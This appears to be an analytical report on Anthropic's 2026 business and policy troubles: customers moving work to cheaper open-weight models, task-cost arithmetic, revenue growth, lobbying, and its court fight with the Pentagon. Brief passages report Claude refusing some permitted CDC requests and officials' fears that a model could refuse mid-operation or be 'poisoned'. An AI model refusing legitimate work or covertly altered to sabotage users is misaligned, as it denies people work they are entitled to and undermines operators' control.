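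The accusations are also awkward for Anthropic because they weaken the argument that closed models are the safe alternative. If Chinese labs can copy much of what Claude does by asking it questions, some of the abilities Anthropic guards behind its API end up in models that anyone can download, without the safeguards. This also strengthens the case for defences against distillation.

### Who would bear the cost of Anthropic's proposals

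Some accounts of the July 2026 backlash include David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture and Reid Hoffman's defence of Anthropic, but both date from October 2025. Sacks kept criticising Anthropic through the summer, and in August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices, known for long queues, that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

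Anthropic tries to influence the rules. It spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But lobbying is regulatory capture only if the rules protect the company from competitors, and Anthropic's proposals differ widely in how much they would do that.

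A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have protected Anthropic most, and Amodei publicly opposed it. His opposition is evidence against the charge, but he voiced it after the letter had drawn dozens of signatures and when supporting a ban would have infuriated many of his customers. It is less clear what Anthropic told officials in private. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that both labs were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models. An official who hears such alarms from the two leading labs may well conclude that a ban is needed, even if neither lab asks for one.

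Chip controls mostly burden Nvidia and the Chinese labs. They slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, but they also follow from Amodei's main fear. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which is roughly the effect Amodei wanted. Mowshowitz said in October that Anthropic still supported these controls while OpenAI was dropping its support.

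State laws give little support to the fear that Anthropic wants to crush startups. SB 53, the California law it backed, places its main duties on companies that train very large models and take in more than $500 million a year. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to most startups. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Anthropic and OpenAI also lobbied for lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI to face the same government reviews as they do, Palazzolo and Efrati reported. Critics can say this burdens rivals, but reviewing only the two leaders would be an odd safety measure, since a slightly weaker model can also be dangerous. Whatever its motive, Anthropic was asking in this case for other big companies to meet a requirement it already faced.

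The draft federal bill that leaked in October suggests a different kind of self-interest. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate in the exchange with Amodei that Mowshowitz reviewed, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block any company's model, including Anthropic's. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Rules of the kind Calvin described would shield Anthropic from regulators more than from competitors. Sacks and the safety advocates therefore have almost opposite complaints. He objects to too much regulation and they object to too little, so evidence for either complaint tends to count against the other.

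### What mandatory testing would cost a small developer

Amodei's post did not estimate the cost of testing, and how heavy a burden it would be depends mostly on which developers have to do it. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, it would add 0.1% to the costs of a lab that spends $1 billion on a model, but 20% to those of a startup that spends $5 million. If the law exempted less capable models, as in the proposals Amodei praised, the startup would pay nothing and the burden would fall on perhaps a few dozen developers worldwide.

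Which models are covered depends on how lawmakers define "sufficiently capable." If they set a fixed capability threshold, more small developers will cross it every year, because building a model of a given strength keeps getting cheaper. If they set the threshold relative to the current frontier, small developers stay exempt for longer, but so do models that would have counted as dangerous a year or two earlier. Because a virus doesn't become less deadly when better models appear, a fixed threshold makes more sense for biological risks.

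Lawmakers would also have to decide who tests modified versions. Open-weight models are useful partly because companies adapt them. If 500 companies each adapted the same model and had to spend $1 million testing their version, the total would be $500 million. If the original developer tested the model once, including the most dangerous version somebody could make from it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the cost would be close to $1 million. Requiring every company to test its own version would suit closed labs very well, but nothing in Amodei's post suggests that he favours this.

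The test may burden open-weight developers most when a model fails it. If a closed model proves too helpful with hacking, its owner can add a classifier and release it the next month, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5. An open-weight developer can't rely on a classifier because users can remove it, so it may have to retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights. A rule that applies equally to all developers could therefore stop some open releases while closed models with the same abilities went on sale. This would be unfair if open weights posed no extra danger, but if they do, the rule is working as intended, even though Anthropic profits from it.

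Supporters of open models object even to much milder rules. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz described the reaction to a bill that, in practice, would have placed expensive requirements on closed frontier labs and no restrictions on open models. Its opponents still objected because they worried about how a hostile government might use the new powers. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while allowing anyone to publish any open model.

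This also exposes a gap in Amodei's position. If Moonshot refused to have a future Kimi model tested, the government could still let American companies use it, but then the requirement would apply to American developers of open-weight models, such as Reflection and Arcee AI, and not to their strongest competitor. Or the government could forbid its use until Moonshot agreed. That would be narrower than the blanket ban Amodei rejects, since Moonshot could end it by submitting to a test, but a startup that had built its product on Kimi would still have to stop using it.

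## Did customers move to cheaper models?

Some companies moved some work away from Claude, and several said so under their own names. Talk of a backlash conflated this with two other claims. The claim that many companies did the same is partly true, since by the summer many American companies were using cheap Chinese models for some work, usually alongside closed ones. The claim that Anthropic lost money as a result is much harder to support, because its sales from July to September were about twelve times what they had been a year earlier.

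The Journal reported on June 11 and July 24, before its article on the backlash, that companies were turning to cheaper models. The executives in those reports talked mostly about their bills.

### Companies that moved work

| Company | What it moved | Where the work went | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail (finds software bugs) | About 90% of its AI work | Its own model and GLM | Cost |
| Lindy (AI assistant) | Email, calendar and meeting tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Cost |
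| Telnyx (infrastructure for AI agents) | Most of the work of its agents | Z.AI's models | A change in Anthropic's terms |
| Harvey (legal AI) | Routine legal tasks | GLM-5.2 | Cost |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | Some of its staff's AI use | Kimi and GLM | Cost |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | "Lower-level work" | Kimi | Quality and cost |
| AT&T (telecoms) | About 40% of its AI work | Open-weight models | Cost |
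| Tinder (dating app) | Some requests from ordinary users | Open-weight models | Cost |
| Spellbook (contract review) | Much of its model spending | OpenAI | Claude for Legal entered its market |

The Journal's June report, which 智东西 summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic急了* (2026), covered Detail and Lindy. Detail's founder, Dan Robinson, said he had moved the work away from Claude and Google's Gemini. Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, said DeepSeek did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model for roughly a tenth of the cost, and that this had saved the company millions of dollars.

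The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek* covered Telnyx, Harvey, Coinbase and DoorDash at the end of July. Telnyx and Harvey still use Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable. At Telnyx, Fable plans the work, open-weight models carry it out and an OpenAI model reviews the results. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 for legal work and set it up to call Fable 5 when a task looks too hard. Coinbase's chief executive said the exchange had halved its AI spending.

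AT&T wants to raise the share of its AI work done with open-weight models from 40% to 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. The company handles 45 billion tokens a day, so a small difference in price adds up quickly. In these accounts, AT&T, Tinder, Coinbase and DoorDash did not say which supplier lost the work, and some of it may have been OpenAI's.

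Claude was sometimes the cheaper choice. The coding company Cursor found that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but $1,339 when the job was split between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Public cases are a poor guide to how many companies switched. Companies have good reason to tell investors that they have cut their AI bills, but those that did so by using a Chinese model may prefer to keep quiet. Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that naming such a model could damage a company's reputation and put off buyers. Congress was already investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models.

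### Price, service and distrust

Most of the named companies moved to save money. Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, estimated in January that the company would spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July its spending had reached a rate of $10 million a year, which was reason enough to look for a cheaper supplier even without any distrust. Kuruvila said he didn't want to see another tenfold rise.

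Telnyx and a company called Strike48 objected more specifically to Anthropic's ability to change what they paid. Telnyx ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model through subscriptions costing $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped customers from using subscriptions with outside agent software. Telnyx's chief executive, David Casem, said paying by usage would have cost about $100,000 a day, so the company rebuilt its system around other models.

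Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of Strike48, told the trade press that Anthropic's price increases on older models had cost his company $30,000 a day for a period. Strike48 had standardised on particular Claude models, and Anthropic then raised their prices and discontinued them. Leehealey blamed both Anthropic and his own company's decision to rely on specific models. He did not say what Strike48 used instead.

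Other customers were unhappy with the service. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that heavy users complained in April that Claude's performance had declined. Liu's startup had moved partly away from Claude for similar reasons. Such customers might well switch to a model that costs just as much if it is faster or more reliable.

Spellbook is the clearest case of a company reacting to competition from Anthropic. The research firm Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook began spending much of its model budget with OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival product, Claude for Legal. Spellbook didn't choose a cheap open-weight model, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to stay out of legal work, so Spellbook seems to have objected to paying a company that was already its rival.

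*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that Fitz Nowlan, an AI executive at the software company SmartBear, saw open-weight models as a way to get lower costs, faster responses and less risk that a lab would release a competing product. In August he was still testing whether the savings justified a switch.

Notion used several suppliers long before Claude Design. Simon Last, a co-founder, said on a podcast that the company worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in its early attempts to build agents, which began after it got access to GPT-4 in late 2022. Notion's customers now buy credits instead of tokens, and an "auto" setting is meant to choose the right model for each task, according to Latent Space's *Notion's Token Town*. So when Notion's Sarah Sachs said after the Figma episode that some companies had trusted Anthropic too much, her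 own company had already protected itself. Figma went further than Notion by investing in its own model, while Notion doesn't plan to train a frontier model.

A customer who only wants to save money would be happy with a cheaper Claude model, while one who distrusts Anthropic would leave even if the alternative cost the same. Companies that put routine work on GLM and kept Fable for hard problems were behaving like customers who wanted to save money.

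### List prices in July and the autumn

The table shows the price of the tokens a model writes, which is usually higher than the separate price of the tokens a customer sends. The July prices for Fable 5 and the Chinese models come from The Next Web, and the autumn prices come from Sacra. The Opus 5 price is calculated as half of Fable 5's, based on a July headline on Wallstreetcn.

| Model | Date | Price per million output tokens |
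|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | July | $50 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | $25 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | July | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | $0.87 |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Autumn | $50 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Autumn | $20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Autumn | $10 |

By the autumn, a company could move to a cheaper model without leaving Anthropic, because Sonnet 5.5 cost a third less than Kimi K3 had in July. Headlines reported that Fable 5 cost 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, but few companies had to choose between those two.

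The Next Web attributed the low Chinese prices to cheaper electricity, a willingness to accept thin margins, and efficiency learned from working without the best American chips. Open weights probably help too, because once Moonshot has published a model, other companies can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training it.

Buyers also need to know how well a model does their own work, which a general ranking doesn't measure. In Lindy's experience, DeepSeek matched Sonnet, but only on tasks such as sorting email and drafting replies. Kuruvila thought frontier models were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so further improvement there would matter little to him. Harvey still pays for Fable 5 to answer legal questions its own model can't handle. All three could be right about their own work, but their conclusions don't establish which model would suit a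 different buyer, such as a hospital.

### What a finished task costs

A cheap model that fails often can cost more than an expensive one that usually succeeds. If a company repeats a task until the answer passes a check, its average cost is:

cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

The division accounts for failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and the company pays for and checks both.

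Suppose each attempt produces 20,000 tokens. At July's output prices, that costs $1.00 with Fable 5 and about 2 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, not counting the text the customer sends. Suppose also that Fable succeeds 90% of the time and DeepSeek 60%. These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on the work.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Finished task with Fable 5 | Finished task with DeepSeek V4-Pro |
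|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $1.17 | $0.11 |
| $1.95 | $3.28 | $3.28 |
| $5.00 | $6.67 | $8.36 |

If a program can check the result for 5 cents, DeepSeek is about ten times cheaper despite failing more often. It would still be cheaper if it succeeded only 6% of the time. But if an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each check, each check costs $5 and Fable is cheaper. DeepSeek would then need to succeed about 75% of the time to match Fable's cost. With the original success rates, the two models cost the same when the employee's check takes just under two minutes.

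This fits the named cases. Companies moved tasks such as sorting email to cheaper models if the work was easy to check or a mistake did little harm. They kept expensive models for planning and for difficult legal questions, where a person has to read the answer carefully.

Cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses. An attempt with Kimi K3 would cost 30 cents if it used 20,000 tokens, but 90 cents if it used 60,000, which would remove most of its price advantage over Fable. OpenAI responded to complaints about cost partly by training GPT-5.6 Sol to use fewer tokens.

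The formula assumes that the check catches every mistake, but an error that reaches a customer may cost far more than any of these amounts. It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are too hard for the cheaper model, and it could fail at them on every attempt.

Harvey's arrangement deals with the second problem. In the example, suppose DeepSeek tries each task once and Fable takes over the 40% that fail. If each check costs 5 cents, the average cost per task is about $0.53, less than half the cost of using Fable alone. If each check costs $5, the average is about $7.68, more than using Fable alone, because someone has to review the failed attempts too. A model that can recognise a hard task before trying it, as Harvey's is supposed to, avoids some of that expense.

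### The cost of running a model yourself

Open-weight models are free to download, but companies have to pay for the computers that run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, a company would need 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to load it. Smaller models need much less. Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October, can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Two desktops could serve only a few people at a time, however.

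Suppose a company's servers and the engineers who maintain them cost $30,000 a month, however much the company uses them. If it finishes 10,000 tasks a month, that adds $3 to the cost of each, well above Fable's total of $1.17 in the example. With a 5-cent check and the same success rates, the company's own servers become cheaper than Fable at about 28,000 finished tasks a month.

But a company can also pay someone else to run the open-weight model. The servers in the example would have to process more than a million tasks a month to cost less than DeepSeek's price of 87 cents per million tokens, and that may be more than they can handle. AT&T might process enough text to justify running its own servers, but most startups would need another reason to do so, such as keeping their data private.

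Even that reason has weakened. Sacra reports that the American company Fireworks hosts Kimi K3 in the United States with zero data retention. A startup can therefore avoid Anthropic's 30-day rule without sending data to China or buying a server, though the security concerns about open-weight models remain. In July, however, the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer these Chinese models, so companies that buy all their software through one of those three had more difficulty getting them.

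### How many companies moved

The most dramatic usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. 智东西 reported that DeepSeek had the largest share there from mid-May. During one week in July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American companies used on the marketplace.

Companies use OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, so its customers are probably among the quickest to try a new model. The figures also leave out anyone who buys directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud company. Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models. If the Chinese tokens cost $4.40 per million and the rest cost $25, then 57% of the tokens would account for about 19% of the spending. OpenRouter cautions that token volume doesn't directly measure users or spending, according to Sacra.

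The change was even sharper on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, where DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. A jump that fast shows that switching takes little effort, so customers could leave DeepSeek just as quickly.

Barry McCardel, who runs the data-analysis company Hex, said in July that about half of its customers had connected Kimi to their work within two weeks (锦缎, *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了*, 2026). Those customers may not rely on Kimi, since connecting a model takes much less commitment than relying on it.

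Surveys cover larger and more cautious companies. The research firm IDC asked 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. One in five reported extensive use. If the sample was random, the margin of error for the 47% figure is about 6 percentage points. The survey is good evidence that ordinary large companies were using Chinese models, but a company could answer yes because of one small experiment, and it might never have used Claude for that work.

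In August, Scott Likens, a senior AI engineer at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that open-weight models were among the three subjects clients raised most, but that he did not yet see companies using them "at scale". His observation is consistent with the IDC survey if most of the 47% were using Chinese models for a few limited tasks.

The payments firm Ramp has the most useful spending data because it can see what companies pay their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report on Ramp's figures for 70,000 companies. Fable 5 had never accounted for more than about 11% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's products.

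The headline is a little misleading, because the figure describes customers who mostly had never adopted Fable. The other 89% of the money also went to Anthropic. Investors and analysts said customers held back because of Fable's price and because older models could do most of the work. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic and presumably stands to gain from sales of its best model.

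Ramp's data has gaps too. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). As a payments firm, Ramp may see those purchases only as part of a cloud bill, and it can't see work that companies have moved to open-weight models on machines they already own.

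None of these sources tracks the same companies over time to show how much of their Claude work they moved and to which models. Without that data, nobody can use the rise of Chinese models to calculate how many customers Anthropic lost.

### Anthropic's revenue

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%.

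The company's first public prospectus, on October 26, had left out the full third-quarter results. Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, treated the omission as suspicious because cheap alternatives had become popular in those months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days after the quarter's end was too soon to have the figures properly prepared and expected them in the next version. The full results appeared a week later.

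Older figures give context for the slowdown. Sacra reports Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 and for the first nine months of that year, so the difference is its revenue for the last quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 47% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
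| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Anthropic grew as fast in the quarter of the backlash as it had at the end of 2025, before Claude Design, Fable 5 or the retention rule. Its growth rate was unusual only in the first half of 2026.

A growing company also has to add more sales each quarter to keep the same growth rate. If Anthropic had added $6.8 billion again in the third quarter, its growth would still have dropped to 59%. But size can't explain the whole slowdown, because the company added about $1.4 billion less than in the second quarter.

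Lower prices account for some of that. In the filing, Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz suggested other causes: users had disliked three successive versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may dip in the summer. He also mentioned Fable's data retention, a risk that Anthropic discusses in the prospectus. Data retention is the only cause on his list that is clearly part of the backlash.

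The government's role is harder to judge. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions. But export controls kept Fable offline mainly in June. That would have lowered second-quarter sales and made third-quarter growth look better, unless customers who left in June stayed away.

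Anthropic may also have lost some sales by enforcing its rules. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms, some of them probably by distilling Claude. Cutting off those customers would slow growth even if no startups had changed their minds about the company.

So the slowdown doesn't show a backlash, but rapid growth doesn't rule one out, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without one. If distrust cost the company 5% of its third-quarter revenue, it would otherwise have taken in about $17.8 billion and grown by 54%. That loss of nearly $900 million in three months would be serious, but it would be impossible to detect in a total that had risen by $5.4 billion.

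Growth among the customers who stay can also hide the loss of others. Sacra puts Anthropic's net dollar retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. If customers who made up a tenth of the original spending had left, retention would still be about 900% as long as the rest spent ten times as much as before.

Tinder's figures show how this could happen even to a company trying to save money. If a customer's use of AI grows tenfold and it moves 40% of the work elsewhere, it still sends its original supplier six times as much work as before. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) similarly argued that a cheaper model reduces the cost of each request but not the number of requests.

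Other figures in the filing are mildly reassuring for Anthropic. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers paid it at least $1 million a year, compared with the more than 1,000 that PitchBook reported in June. Revenue that customers had committed to but Anthropic had not yet booked rose from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion during the quarter, according to Sacra. Customers planning to leave don't usually sign larger contracts. But many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no other commitment, so they can cut their spending much faster than Figma's customers can.

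The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half. Sacra interprets the decline as a sign of broader adoption. It could also mean that some of the largest buyers, who save the most by switching, had begun moving work elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, and the total isn't enough to tell them apart.

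The best way to measure the backlash would be to compare similar startups. If legal startups such as Spellbook cut their spending on Claude after Claude for Legal came out, while startups in markets Anthropic hadn't entered did not, competition would be a likely cause. Anthropic could use its billing records to make this comparison for all of them, though it has little reason to publish the result.

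### Anthropic's response

Anthropic kept Fable's price the same and cut prices on its cheaper models. It released Opus 5 on July 24, four days before the Journal's article on the backlash, and one of its executives told the Journal that customers could choose either intelligence or price within Anthropic's own range. Anthropic later cut the price again with Opus 5.5, from $25 per million output tokens to $20. A customer who used Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1 stayed with Anthropic but paid 40% as much for the same number of tokens.

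The labs also offered free usage. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer-support company Pylon, said he saw "zero loyalty" among customers. He estimated that one unnamed AI supplier had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens in 2026. A company receiving that much has a good reason to threaten to leave, even if it isn't angry with its supplier.

By September, speakers at a conference were saying that open-weight models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping businesses control costs while getting as much or more out of AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

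Patience argues that open-weight models don't need to win market share to affect what the labs can charge. The $600 million in price cuts and discounts is therefore the best available estimate of what cheaper competition cost Anthropic in the third quarter. It is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's price cuts must have contributed and lower prices probably persuaded some customers to use Claude more. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, listed collapsing prices, stronger rivals and rising bills as the three main threats to the company.

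Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to slow the pace of AI development alarmed some startup customers in September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup whose product works 80% of the time may be counting on the next model to fix the rest, and may have told its investors so. Switching between the two labs wouldn't help, because both had made the promise. Such a startup might turn to Chinese developers, who hadn't promised to slow down, even if Anthropic's prices were low and its motives sincere.

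The worry may have been premature. Mowshowitz interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

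## How isolated Anthropic was before its stock market listing

On July 29, as retellings of the Journal's article spread, Axios called Anthropic the world's most valuable startup and "its most isolated AI leader". The unsigned open letter was one reason, but Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court and had only recently restored its best models after the US government forced them offline.

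By July, others publicly disagreed with Anthropic on several policy questions, but among its large partners, only the Pentagon had clearly stopped doing business with it.

### The break with the Pentagon

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, which Judge Rita Lin signed on August 27, also describes how the relationship broke down.

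In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

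On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that national security depended on it, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

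The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The armed forces had already used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted, so Anthropic was not refusing to work with the military.

The formal letter that followed was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On this reading, a software company with one military contract could keep using Claude for everything else.

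### The arguments about control

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not be able to limit a military operation, whatever its intentions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anyone. An officer in the middle of an attack could not reasonably wait for a supplier's permission, yet Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the two limits.

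Anthropic's reply was mostly technical. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the requests, change the model or switch it off, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

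A model can still refuse a user's request without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon had its own version with fewer restrictions. The incident shows that the concern about refusals was real, but it is poor evidence of hostility on Anthropic's part.

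The officials' own conduct also contradicted their stated fear of sabotage. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a four-page memo on March 2. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

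| Measure | Whom it affected | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement of February 27 | Every military contractor, including for civilian work | Lin blocked it |
| First designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Second designation | Military contracts | The appeals court upheld it on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

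Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She cited the two announcements, in which Hegseth wrote of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the fact that the Pentagon had recorded no such security concern before the dispute became public. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court majority rejected the charge of retaliation and thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier that had refused the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If he meant models refusing requests, Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access an installed model doesn't fully address his concern.

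On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

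### The contractors and the August 31 deadline

Some contractors did leave. Before Lin's first ruling, companies that used Claude in government work had begun to review their contracts, and many were looking for a way to end them. One partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work had nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them.

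The anonymous Reddit post about an August 31 deadline is unverified, but it fits this pattern, and a defence contractor might well write the notice it describes. According to the post, the notice banned the Claude apps, Claude Code and any access through a cloud company, and warned employees that ignoring it would hurt the firm's ability to complete existing contracts and win new ones.

The notice's deadline is plausible too. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into suppliers' contracts. That period ended on September 1, one day after the notice's deadline. Lin had suspended the instruction in March, but the second designation was still in force, and a cautious contractor could have kept to the original timetable. However, anyone who knew of the March memo could also have invented a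 notice with a plausible deadline.

The Pentagon made its break with Anthropic sound more complete than it was. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Hegseth's boast that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". That week, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, so as much as a third may still have depended on Claude three months after the ban.

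### The export controls of June

The dispute with the White House and the Commerce Department was shorter but hurt ordinary customers more. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government used export controls to force Fable and Mythos offline. They came back on July 1.

According to Axios, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and that dispute set off the controls. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the following weekend to argue against them. Axios doesn't describe the flaw, so its account doesn't show who was right. The models' return doesn't show this either, because officials might have lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw or after realising they had overreacted.

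The episode put Anthropic in an awkward position because it had proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company can want such a regulator and still contest a particular finding, as aircraft makers do, but critics could fairly ask how Anthropic would behave when a regulator ruled against it. The episode also gave Anthropic a reason to want published standards and a way to appeal, though neither would be much help to customers who suddenly lost access to a model.

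Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government were better than either dispute suggests. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's order, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and both sides seem to have wanted to continue. News reports from around that time, which Lin cited, said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model, so some officials were evidently asking for it while others quarreled with Anthropic over it. The White House also sided with Anthropic that month in accusing Chinese companies of distillation.

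### Who defended Anthropic

Much of the industry took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reported in March that Microsoft had backed Anthropic in court, as had trade groups representing Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy and later attacked Fable 5's hidden limits, called the designation by far the most damaging policy decision he had ever seen. Some of Anthropic's investors tried to mediate.

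Even OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei had called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal "just straight up lies" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

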